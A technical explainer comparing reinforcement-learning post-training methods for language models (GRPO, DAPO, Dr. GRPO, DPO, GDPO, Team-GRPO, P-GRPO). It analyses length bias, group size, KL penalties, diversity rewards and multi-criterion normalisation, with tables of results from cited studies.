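*DAPO* (2025) keeps the standard deviation but divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in a group has equal weight. The table shows the weight on each token, in thousandths, under the three methods for a group with two right and two wrong responses, assuming a fixed divisor of 1,000 for Dr. GRPO.

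| Response | Tokens | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 200 | +1.25 | +0.50 | +0.125 |
| Right, long | 600 | +0.42 | +0.50 | +0.125 |
| Wrong, short | 200 | −1.25 | −0.50 | −0.125 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.125 |

GRPO penalizes each token of the short wrong answer five times as much as each token of the long one. Dr. GRPO's smaller numbers don't matter, because a higher learning rate can make up for them. But DAPO's divisor still depends on the lengths of the group's responses, while Dr. GRPO's is the same for every group.

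This length bias complicates a well-known observation about DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose responses grew steadily longer during training. Many people took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. The Dr. GRPO paper tested the bias by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition maths with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses got longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the rise in reward had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited their length and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model also produced longer responses under GRPO. The bias thus explains part of the growth in length, and the rest may well reflect useful reasoning. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length divisor.

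The same paper also found the bias in PPO code. All five of the popular open-source implementations it examined divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't call for it. Code labelled "GRPO" may also no longer use the original divisor. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), DAPO's version is now the standard GRPO loss in common training packages such as TRL.

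DAPO also sets separate limits for raising and lowering a token's probability, with more room to raise it. Under PPO's usual limit of 0.2, there is no benefit to raising a token's probability from 1% to more than 1.2% within a batch, so rare tokens become more likely only slowly. A higher upper limit lets the policy explore more. DAPO drops the KL penalty, as *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes, and adds a length term to the correctness reward to discourage overlong responses. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes the length term as a way to make training more efficient. Unlike the other changes, this term alters the reward itself, so a correct answer can score lower for being too long.

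### Groups in which every response gets the same reward

When all responses to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, however bad the responses are. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run on 30 safety prompts that produced no learning, while a run on 1,000 prompts did. Its proposed explanation is that training returned to each of the 30 prompts about 80 times, and a prompt stopped contributing once its responses all got the same reward, even if all of them were unsafe. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because the researchers didn't record how many groups had identical rewards.

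If the responses are independent, the probability that all G are correct or all G are wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 maths problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts.

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of groups that are unanimous | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

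Drawing groups of eight from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula is accurate here. Larger groups can't bring the share below about 11%, because Llama-3.1-8B never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. These figures are for one fixed model and a broad set of problems. The share would change as the policy improved during training, and a developer who selected problems of medium difficulty would waste far fewer responses.

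DAPO uses dynamic sampling, which discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups. Every group in the batch then provides a learning signal, but the developer must also generate the responses that are discarded. Bay and Yearick compared the methods in a simulation of 6,000 prompts with groups of eight. GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%, while Dr. GRPO reached 88% in the same number of steps. DAPO was the fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Some of Dr. GRPO's lag may come from smaller steps, since removing the division by the group's standard deviation at least halves every update unless the learning rate is raised. In a language model, learning one prompt can also help or harm performance on another, but the simulation excluded this effect by giving each prompt its own parameter.

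### How large a group should be

Hard and easy prompts need larger groups than prompts of medium difficulty. Bay and Yearick calculate how many responses a group needs for the expected update to reach 95% of the size it would have with a large group.

| Chance of a right answer | Unanimous groups at G = 8 | Group size needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 11 |
| 30% or 70% | 6% | 14 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 36 |
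| 5% or 95% | 66% | 69 |

This helps show where a fixed group size is too small, but 95% of the large-group update is a sensible target only for a developer who wants the arcsine objective. If the objective is p itself, a group of two already gives the right expected direction, and extra responses only reduce noise.

A developer could also vary the group size by prompt. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example in which every question gets eight responses, but a hard question yields no right answers and an easier one needs fewer attempts.

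Experiments suggest that the best group size also depends on the computation budget. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 with 7-billion-parameter models. For the same number of distinct training samples, groups of 32 gave the lowest test loss. For the same amount of computation, small groups were better on a low budget and large ones on a high budget.

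Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) go further in *It Takes Two* and train with groups of two. They report that this matched the performance of groups of 16 with an eighth of the responses and over 70% less training time. Problem difficulty probably limits how widely the result applies. If the policy is right half the time, half of all pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, but at a 5% success rate, fewer than 10% do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises using pairs mainly when the policy succeeds 30% to 70% of the time, and larger groups for hard problems.

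### Where GRPO settles when it has a penalty

Vojnovic and Yun point out that in a group of two, the response with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the gap between their rewards. B therefore gets the same advantage when grouped with A, which it leads by 0.53, as when grouped with C, which it leads by 1.52. In groups of this size, only the ranking of the reward model's scores affects the advantages.

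GRPO's penalty also differs from the standard one. In standard RLHF, the penalty is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

GRPO's estimate, u − log u − 1, has the correct average value when the responses come from the current policy. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and the optimiser differentiates the estimate only for responses it has already sampled. It ignores the fact that changing the policy would also change which responses turn up. Vojnovic and Yun show that the resulting gradient is that of the divergence taken the other way round:

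$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}$$

This divergence becomes infinite if the policy completely abandons any response that the reference policy writes.

To find out where training ends up, they look for stationary policies, which further GRPO training would leave unchanged. They ignore clipping and assume that the policy can represent any distribution. Let a(y) be the average advantage of response y when the rest of its group comes from the same policy. Since the advantages in a group sum to zero, their condition simplifies to

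$$\pi(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{1-a(y)/\beta}$$

for every response that the policy still writes. The standard optimum instead multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales.

In the example of the email to the professor, the reference policy writes the polite reply 10% of the time. The polite reply gets a reward of 1 and the blunt one gets 0. The table shows how often each trained policy would write the polite reply.

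| β | Standard RLHF | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 32% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 59% | 84% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 91% | 99.2% |

At the same β, GRPO moves further from the reference policy than standard RLHF when the penalty is strong, but gives the worse reply more often when the penalty is weak. GRPO also ignores the scale of the rewards. If the polite reply earned 10 instead of 1, standard RLHF with β = 1 would make the policy polite over 99.9% of the time, while the GRPO columns would stay the same. A β that works for one method is therefore a poor guide to choosing β for the other.

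The job-offer example also shows the loss of reward gaps. With β = 0.1, a uniform reference and groups of two, GRPO with the fitted scores ends up producing B 94% of the time and A and C about 3% each. Standard RLHF produces B 99.5% of the time and A in most of the remaining cases, because A scores far higher than C.

Two changes bring GRPO close to the standard optimum. Multiplying the penalty estimate by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's corrects for the change in sampling and restores the usual divergence. Removing the division by the standard deviation restores the reward gaps. Developers who set β to zero, as many do when they score responses with automatic checks, avoid the mismatch in the penalty.

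### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

*It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*, by Wu and colleagues, argues that GRPO works by contrasting good responses with bad ones, as DPO does, so it doesn't need large groups for precise averages.

*When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) rewrites GRPO's objective for right-or-wrong rewards as a sum over every pair of a right and a wrong response in the group. Ignoring clipping and the penalty, each pair contributes g_right − g_wrong to the update, the same kind of difference that makes up DPO's gradient. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states this as a theorem, under which GRPO and DPO are equivalent "up to positive weighting".

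But that qualification allows large differences. Stored and online DPO also train on the same kind of contrast and differ only in how much weight each pair gets over training, yet in the job-offer example, one ended up favouring B and the other A.

GRPO gives every pair of a right and a wrong response in a group the same weight, which depends only on how many of the group's responses are right. In DPO, a pair's weight shrinks as its implicit-reward gap widens. GRPO with groups of two would instead give a pair the same weight every time it appeared. GRPO's updates fade because the policy produces fewer wrong responses, which makes these mixed pairs rare.

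Standard DPO also keeps training on stored pairs after the policy has stopped producing anything like them. This matters for likelihood displacement, in which both responses in a pair lose probability to responses outside it. DPO's loss does not penalize this shift, even when the outside responses are wrong. With right-or-wrong rewards and no penalty, GRPO's expected update is the gradient of an increasing function of p, the probability of a correct answer, averaged over prompts. A small enough step therefore raises that average, which falls when probability moves from right answers to wrong ones.

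DPO and GRPO are most similar when DPO trains online, with a checker labeling fresh responses. At the first step, the policy equals the reference, so DPO weights all pairs equally. Averaging the DPO loss over all right–wrong pairs in a group, as in the All-Pairs version of GroupDPO, then gives an update in the same direction as GRPO's for that group. With one right and one wrong response per prompt, the two updates differ only by a constant factor. They diverge once the policy changes, because DPO's weight for each pair then depends on how the policy's probabilities for the two responses have shifted from the reference's.

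So "secretly DPO" fairly describes the contrast inside a GRPO update, but not the whole method. GRPO's success with groups of two doesn't prove that the two methods are the same, since that version still uses fresh responses and GRPO's weights. It is good evidence that GRPO can work without a precise estimate of the average reward, a more useful finding for a developer paying for the responses.

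## When scores depend on the group or combine several criteria

Subtracting the group mean is harmless when each response's reward depends on that response alone, but some rewards also depend on the other responses in the group. For example, a developer who wants varied answers might add a bonus for responses that differ from the rest of their group. Developers also often combine several criteria, such as correctness and format, by adding their scores into one reward, and the sum can hide which criteria a response met.

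### Why a diversity bonus can vanish

GRPO in effect compares a response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. If a response raises the others' rewards by being different from them, it also raises the average it is compared with.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out exactly what this does. Let own(y) be the reward that response y can expect for itself, and ext(y) the total reward its groupmates can expect when y is in the group. For a group of G responses, the gradient of the group's average reward is

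$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\mathrm{own}(y)+\mathrm{ext}(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

GRPO without the standard deviation step instead follows, on average, a positive multiple of

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\mathrm{own}(y)-\frac{1}{G-1}\,\mathrm{ext}(y)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big]$$

A response's effect on its groupmates' scores, ext(y), should have a weight of +1, but GRPO gives it a weight of −1/(G − 1). For ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same for every response, so it drops out and the two expressions agree. When ext(y) differs between responses, GRPO rewards a response for lowering its groupmates' scores. Plain REINFORCE, which has no group baseline, gives ext(y) a weight of zero.

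The error is largest with two responses. Suppose a user asks for a name for a horse, each suggestion gets a quality score q, and both get a bonus λd that grows with the distance d between them. The first response's reward minus the second's is

$$(q_1+\lambda d)-(q_2+\lambda d)=q_1-q_2$$

The bonus has disappeared, so two different names of equal quality both get an advantage of zero, just as two copies of the same name do. Raising λ doesn't change this. Neither does dividing by the standard deviation, which with two responses keeps only the sign of q₁ − q₂. Training therefore moves the policy towards the single best name, as it would without the bonus.

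In larger groups, a pairwise bonus keeps less than half of its proper weight, a third with four responses and three sevenths with eight. A developer can compensate by multiplying λ by 3 with four responses, or by 7/3 with eight. This works only if the bonus is the same for both members of a pair. DARLING, a published method, multiplies each response's quality by its distance from the others, and no value of λ restores the right gradient for such rewards. The practical loss may still be small. In exact calculations on small examples, the best λ recovered on average 11% of the achievable objective with two responses, 89% with four and 96% with eight.

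The correction, Team-GRPO, credits each response with what it adds to the group. If R is the total reward of a set of responses, computed as though that set were the whole group, the advantage of response k is

$$A_k=R(\text{all }G)-\frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\text{all except }k)$$

This is G times the change in the group's average reward from adding response k. With two responses, removing one leaves nothing to measure diversity against, so Gao and colleagues subtract an estimate based on the other response and the rest of the batch. A bonus built from pairwise distances needs no extra model calls because the distances are already available, but a judge that reads the whole group has to run G more times. The updates also have higher variance than RLOO's, up to about twice as high in most of the cases Gao and colleagues computed.

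### A test on survey answers

Diversity matters most when people disagree and the developer wants the policy's answers to reflect the range of opinion. GlobalOpinionQA pairs survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Gao and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to answer with a single letter as if it were a randomly selected adult from a given country. They wanted the distribution of its answers over many samples to match that country's shares.

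Let t(y) be the share of people who chose answer y. The reward is 2t(y) minus the fraction of groupmates that gave the same answer, so popular answers get a higher reward but repetition within the group reduces it. On average, this reward is highest when the policy matches the survey. With two responses, though, the repetition penalty applies equally to both and cancels, leaving only a push towards the most popular answer. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, the theory predicts that GRPO ends at 100% yes with groups of two, 80% with groups of four and 73% with groups of eight. Even with unlimited group size, the share would fall only to 70%.

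The table gives the squared error between the model's answer shares and people's on 510 questions it hadn't seen in training. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

| Group size | GRPO | Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 0.074 |
| 8 | 0.179 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, GRPO made the model much less representative than it was before training. On 97% of the test items, at least nine in ten of its samples gave the same answer. REINFORCE without a baseline reached 0.131, so the group baseline made results worse in this setting.

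The test suits the theory well, which limits how far its results generalise. It covers one model, answers chosen from a short list, and 200 training steps without a KL penalty. The reward is also an unbiased estimate of the negative test error, up to a constant, so following its true gradient should work. The test doesn't show how a single written answer should represent people who disagree.

A second experiment used open-ended requests and a reward like DARLING's. Out of ten samples per prompt, the untrained model gave 4.33 distinct answers on average, GRPO with groups of two gave 2.65 and Team-GRPO gave 4.56. When asked for a random prime below 50, the GRPO model gave the same answer, 23, seven times out of ten. But its individual answers scored higher for quality than Team-GRPO's, at 9.04 against 8.51. The reward trades some quality for diversity, so someone who reads only one answer might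 prefer the GRPO model.

### Win rates within the group

A developer with a preference model can skip scores and reward each response with its average win rate against its groupmates. This also makes rewards depend on the group, but here the baseline is harmless. Win rates within a group always add up to the same total, so whatever one response gains, the others lose. Penalising a response for helping its groupmates therefore pushes in the same direction as rewarding it for winning, and only makes the update larger by a factor of G/(G − 1). The group's average reward is always 50%, regardless of how good the policy is, so it can't be used to measure progress.

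The three answers about the job offer show how this differs from a fixed reward model. A beats each of B and C 55% of the time, and B always beats C. If a comparison between identical answers counts as half a win, each answer's expected reward depends on how often the policy currently writes each of the three.

| Policy's shares of A, B, C | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
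| A third each | 53.3% | 65.0% | 31.7% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 52.8% | 52.8% | 25.3% |
| 50%, 49%, 1% | 52.5% | 48.0% | 23.0% |

If C makes up a fraction c of the samples, A's win rate minus B's is 0.05 − 0.5c, so A has the higher win rate only when c is below 0.1.

Replicator dynamics, from evolutionary biology, provides a simple model of training in which each answer's share grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its win rate minus the average. Starting from equal shares, B pulls ahead at first because there are many Cs to beat, and its share peaks at about 53%. As C becomes rarer, B wins less often. A catches up with B when C's share is down to about 1%, then slowly rises toward 100%. A real network would take a different path because training on one answer also affects others, and a KL penalty would stop it short of 100% A.

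The reward model fitted earlier scores B at 1.52 and A at 0.99, however rare C becomes. Under replicator dynamics with those scores, B's share keeps growing relative to A's until B has the entire share. Scoring by win rate instead leads to the majority's choice, as does Nash learning without a penalty.

Vojnovic and Yun show that standard GRPO with two responses uses only the order of their rewards. It can therefore produce the same outcome even when raters give numerical scores. Suppose a randomly chosen rater from the population with the flexible majority scores both A and B. The majority gives them 1 and 0.9, and the minority gives them 0 and 1. After division by the standard deviation, A's advantage is +1 in 55% of cases and −1 in the rest. It averages +0.10, so training favours A. Without the division, it averages −0.20 and training favours B, which has the higher average utility.

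### Adding criteria before or after normalising

The same division causes trouble when a reward is the sum of scores for several criteria. Suppose a response receives 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for the right format, and the policy generates two responses. If the first response meets neither criterion and the second meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second meets both, the totals are 0 and 2. The advantages are −1 and +1 in both cases, so the second response receives the same advantage whether it meets one criterion or both.

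*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, proposes normalising each criterion within the group before adding the results. Totals of 0 and 1 still give −1 and +1, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −2 and +2. A final step rescales the whole batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of criteria.

In larger groups, separate normalisation also changes which criteria count most. The table shows four responses, with GDPO's advantages before the batch is rescaled.

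| Correct answer | Right format | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

The correct response now gets more credit than the well-formatted ones because correctness is rarer in this group. Davis and Recht's argument implies that, with pass/fail criteria and very large groups, GDPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p summed over the criteria, where p is each criterion's pass rate. Besides preserving information, the method therefore gives extra weight to criteria that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always meets.

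GDPO can still lose distinctions between responses. If two of three responses meet only the first of two equally weighted criteria and the third meets only the second, each response's normalised scores cancel when added, so all three get zero. Liu and colleagues cite this case as one where GDPO gives non-zero advantages, but that is true only before the scores are added.

In their first experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The results are averages over five runs.

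| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Dropping the division gives totals of 1 and 2 different scores, but the model still never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the correctness reward has a range six times as wide as the format reward's, so groups whose responses differ only in format produce small updates unless something scales them up.

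Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Plan-R1*, which used GRPO to train a planner for self-driving cars rather than a language model. In nearly 80% of the groups, no plan violated safety, and the plans differed mainly in things like comfort. Dividing by the standard deviation made those small differences count as much as collisions. The planner's collision-avoidance score in simulation was 94.8 before this training. It fell to 93.9 with GRPO but rose to 97.3 when they divided by a fixed constant instead. Dividing by the standard deviation helps when small differences in reward matter, but hurts when the developer made them small on purpose.

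Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On a hard competition test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 29.8% right before this training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. It exceeded the limit in 91.5% of responses before training, 10.8% after GRPO and 6.5% after GDPO. GDPO therefore made answers much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. On coding tasks with three rewards, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but those trained with GDPO produced fewer bugs and overlong responses.

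Normalising each reward separately doesn't determine which criterion should take priority. Because length is easier to control than correctness, models trained with either method learned to write short answers within about 100 steps, and correctness initially fell. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on the competition test from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

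Other researchers have used GDPO for tasks with several rewards, including rewriting prompts for image generators in *APE* (2026) and answering questions with a search engine in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

### Several dimensions of preference

GDPO needs a developer to name the criteria. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, learn them from ordinary preference pairs, using a model that compares responses along several dimensions at once. In each dimension, the model places a response at a point (u, v) in a plane. Its score against a response at (u′, v′) is

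$$s=v\,u'-u\,v'$$

Swapping the responses flips the sign of the score. Three points spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle in which each beats the next. The model adds up the dimensions, with weights that depend on the prompt, and a logistic function turns the sum into a probability of preference.

During training, the method averages each response's scores against the others in its group for each dimension, then normalises each dimension separately before combining them. It also tracks how much of the variation in scores comes from each dimension. If one dimension starts to dominate, perhaps because the policy has learned to win with long answers, the method lowers that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

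Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way and compared the result with GRPO using a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the same preference data. On AlpacaEval, the new method had a length-corrected win rate of 56.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 41.9% for GRPO. The new method's responses were also about 15% shorter.

Their other runs help show where the gain came from. With one dimension instead of three, the win rate was 44.2%. Normalising all the dimensions together lowered the win rate by about 4 points, and switching off the automatic reweighting lowered it by 3.7, or by 8.7 after two more passes through the data. The preference model alone doesn't explain the result, since two older methods that reduce its output to one number did slightly worse with it than with the Bradley-Terry model.

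The theoretical case is weaker. Umer and colleagues prove that their method rejects a policy that improves one dimension at the expense of the others, but only if the weighted losses exceed the weighted gain, which is true of any weighted sum. The method also can't protect a quality that the preference model failed to learn. Nobody chose what the three dimensions mean. The main comparison uses one starting model, one preference dataset and automated judges, so the evidence is promising but doesn't show which approach is better in general.

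### Normalising by rater group

Rewards can also differ in scale because they come from different people. If users who like short answers usually give high scores and users who want technical detail usually give low ones, a score of 0.5 is poor from the first group and good from the second. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, a paper from Apple, keep a running mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p of all past rewards from each group of users p. In their method, P-GRPO, the advantage is

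$$A=\frac{r-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

They argue that ordinary GRPO favours the majority because it ignores these differences. But GRPO already compares responses to the same prompt, and in their setting the prompt includes the user's profile, so a low-scoring group's responses are compared only with each other. Since μ_p comes from past responses, subtracting it doesn't change the average gradient either. Only the change of divisor matters, because GRPO scales each prompt by the spread of its own rewards, while P-GRPO uses one scale for all of a user group's prompts. P-GRPO therefore maximises each group's average reward, measured in units of that group's usual spread.

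In the clearest test, an 8-billion-parameter model had to pick the film a user watched next. It was right 75.7% of the time when trained with P-GRPO and 71.9% with GRPO, and P-GRPO slightly narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served user groups, from 12.5 to 11.3 points. In another comparison in the same paper, with four films to choose from, P-GRPO had a smaller lead of 65.8% to 63.8%. Assigning users to groups at random removed the benefit, so the groups have to reflect real differences.

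Gains in writing were mostly small. On book reviews, the similarity between the model's text and a real review rose only from 0.527 to 0.530, although a judge model preferred P-GRPO's reviews in every group. Those groups came from the star rating of the review, a rough stand-in for a reader's taste. (The paper also compares P-GRPO with a method called GDPO, but this is Group Distributional Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO unrelated to Nvidia's.)

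P-GRPO trains a policy with information about which group it is serving, so when groups disagree about A and B, it can answer each one differently instead of choosing for everyone. If the policy can't distinguish the groups, it has to use one answer for all of them, and dividing by σ_p determines how much each group's preferences count. A group whose scores vary little has a smaller σ_p and so more influence per point, whether its members care less or use a narrower part of the scale.

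## Choosing and combining signals: what controlled comparisons show

Most experiments described so far come from papers that introduce a method and test it against a few baselines. A developer choosing between signals needs comparisons in which little else changes. Ideally, the methods would share the source of the judgements, the prompts, the starting model, the number of generated responses and the amount of tuning. None of the studies below matches all of these, so it matters which ones differ in each study.

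### What happens when the conditions don't match

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) compared DPO with direct reward training, their term for using GRPO to maximise a judge's average score for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3-4B, on prompts from Anthropic's public preference dataset, HH-RLHF. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the original chat model. A language model judged the pairs, and the win rates exclude ties.

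| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| DPO only | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward only | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |

After supervised fine-tuning, DPO beats direct reward training by 8 points on Qwen but trails it by 22 points on Gemma. The error bars don't overlap in either case, though they cover only the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs.

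DPO and direct reward training used different judgements. DPO's preferred responses were demonstrations by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, and its rejected responses came from Qwen, even when the model being trained was Gemma. The scores for direct reward training came from a larger Gemma model. DPO also ran for 250 steps and direct reward training for 1,250. Any of these differences could have caused the reversal, but the first row of the table suggests that the preferred responses did. Imitating the GPT-5.1 demonstrations helped Qwen a great deal and Gemma not at all, so using them as preferred responses in DPO probably did little for Gemma either.

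Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, say that a fair test of a method that relies on a reward model needs a rival that uses the same reward model, the same prompts and a matched generation budget. They concede that their own experiment falls short, because it compares such a method with DPO, which has no reward model. The experiment is also very small. Their 410-million-parameter model picked the preferred response in 56% of held-out pairs, compared with 52% for DPO and 50% expected by chance.

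### Fresh responses against stored ones

In 2024, researchers mostly asked whether DPO could replace PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) raised the problem that DPO can learn to favour a response that appears in none of its training pairs.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares the two methods using the same base models and preference data. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. The comparison does not separate the effects of PPO's three differences from DPO, which are a separate reward model, responses generated during training and a different update rule.

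In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a 2025 paper from Meta, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues separate the effect of how fresh the responses are from the effect of the update rule. Every run started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model. An answer checker judged responses to maths problems, and a public reward model called Athene judged responses to ordinary user requests. The researchers varied how often they refreshed the copy of the model that writes the responses. In offline DPO, this copy remained the starting model throughout, and in online DPO, they refreshed it at every step. They called anything in between semi-online.

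| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Switching from offline to online DPO added 5 points on Math500 and 30 on AlpacaEval. Switching from online DPO to GRPO made almost no difference in maths, lowered the AlpacaEval score and raised the Arena-Hard score. In this setting, generating new responses during training mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO.

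In semi-online training on maths, refreshing the model only every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing it every step, scoring 58.9% on Math500. This lets a developer generate responses for many steps in parallel without stopping to copy new weights. On chat requests, refreshing the model every 100 steps made training too unstable, so Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed it every 5 or 10 steps.

The comparison holds the judge, prompts and starting model fixed, but not the information each run gets from the judge. In the online runs, the judge scores responses that reflect what the policy has just learned. In the offline run, it scores only responses from the starting model. The more current feedback is an advantage of online training, but it means the gain doesn't come from the loss function. The version of GRPO in these experiments is also closer to Dr. GRPO than to the original algorithm.

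Online training also had side effects. On maths, the policy's choice of each next token became much more predictable, and adding a term to the loss to prevent this didn't reliably work. On chat requests, responses grew longer because the reward model tends to score longer responses higher. To account for this, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward on held-out prompts, and AlpacaEval's win rate also corrects for length.

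Likelihood displacement was less of a problem in the online maths runs than the refusal experiments might suggest. The probability of the preferred responses didn't fall substantially, and adding a supervised term to the loss didn't help. Averaging the loss over every pair of a right and a wrong response did no better than using one random pair. Leng and colleagues had found both changes useful, so the benefit evidently depends on the model and the settings.

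### How much the loss function matters

Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for DPO's loss. For *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) implemented many of them in one codebase and trained Qwen 2.5 chat models in about 240 runs, all with the same optimiser and learning rate. The training problems came from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The table shows test accuracy at three model sizes, in billions of parameters (B).

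| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run |

At 1.5B parameters, GRPO is 8.9 points ahead of DPO. Fresh responses may not explain the whole gap, because the two runs differ in other ways too. DPO trained on stored pairs of the model's own responses, while GRPO generated four new responses to each prompt and took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning. Li also tried two other GRPO-style losses, which reached only 39.6% and 5.2%, so the spread among online methods is far larger than the gap between GRPO and DPO. On MATH, a harder test that the models hadn't trained on, GRPO's lead almost disappears, with GRPO at 26.6% and DPO at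 26.5%.

At 7B, the order of the offline methods almost reverses. SimPO moves from last to first and supervised fine-tuning from first to last, though IPO stays ahead of KTO. Li trained the 7B models with LoRA, which saves resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. LoRA made little difference at 3B, so Li attributes the reversal to model size. There were no online runs above 1.5B, so we can't tell whether GRPO would have kept its lead.

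Most of the reversal comes from formatting. The scores in the table count an answer only if it appears in the expected format. Li also scored the 7B models with a looser rule for finding the answer. SimPO's accuracy fell 4.9 points to 80.9%, and that of supervised fine-tuning rose 3.9 points to 80.3%, so SimPO's lead shrank from more than nine points to less than one. The scoring rule made an even larger difference at 3B, where the model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the looser one before any training. A developer who compared methods only by strict accuracy would mainly learn which one teaches the answer format best.

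Li found that none of 19 DPO variants significantly beat DPO itself in a separate set of 100 runs at 1.5B parameters, with five runs for each loss. SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, by 11.5 points. The best variant, ORPO, combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term and needs no reference policy. It scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but the difference wasn't significant after Li corrected for the 19 comparisons.

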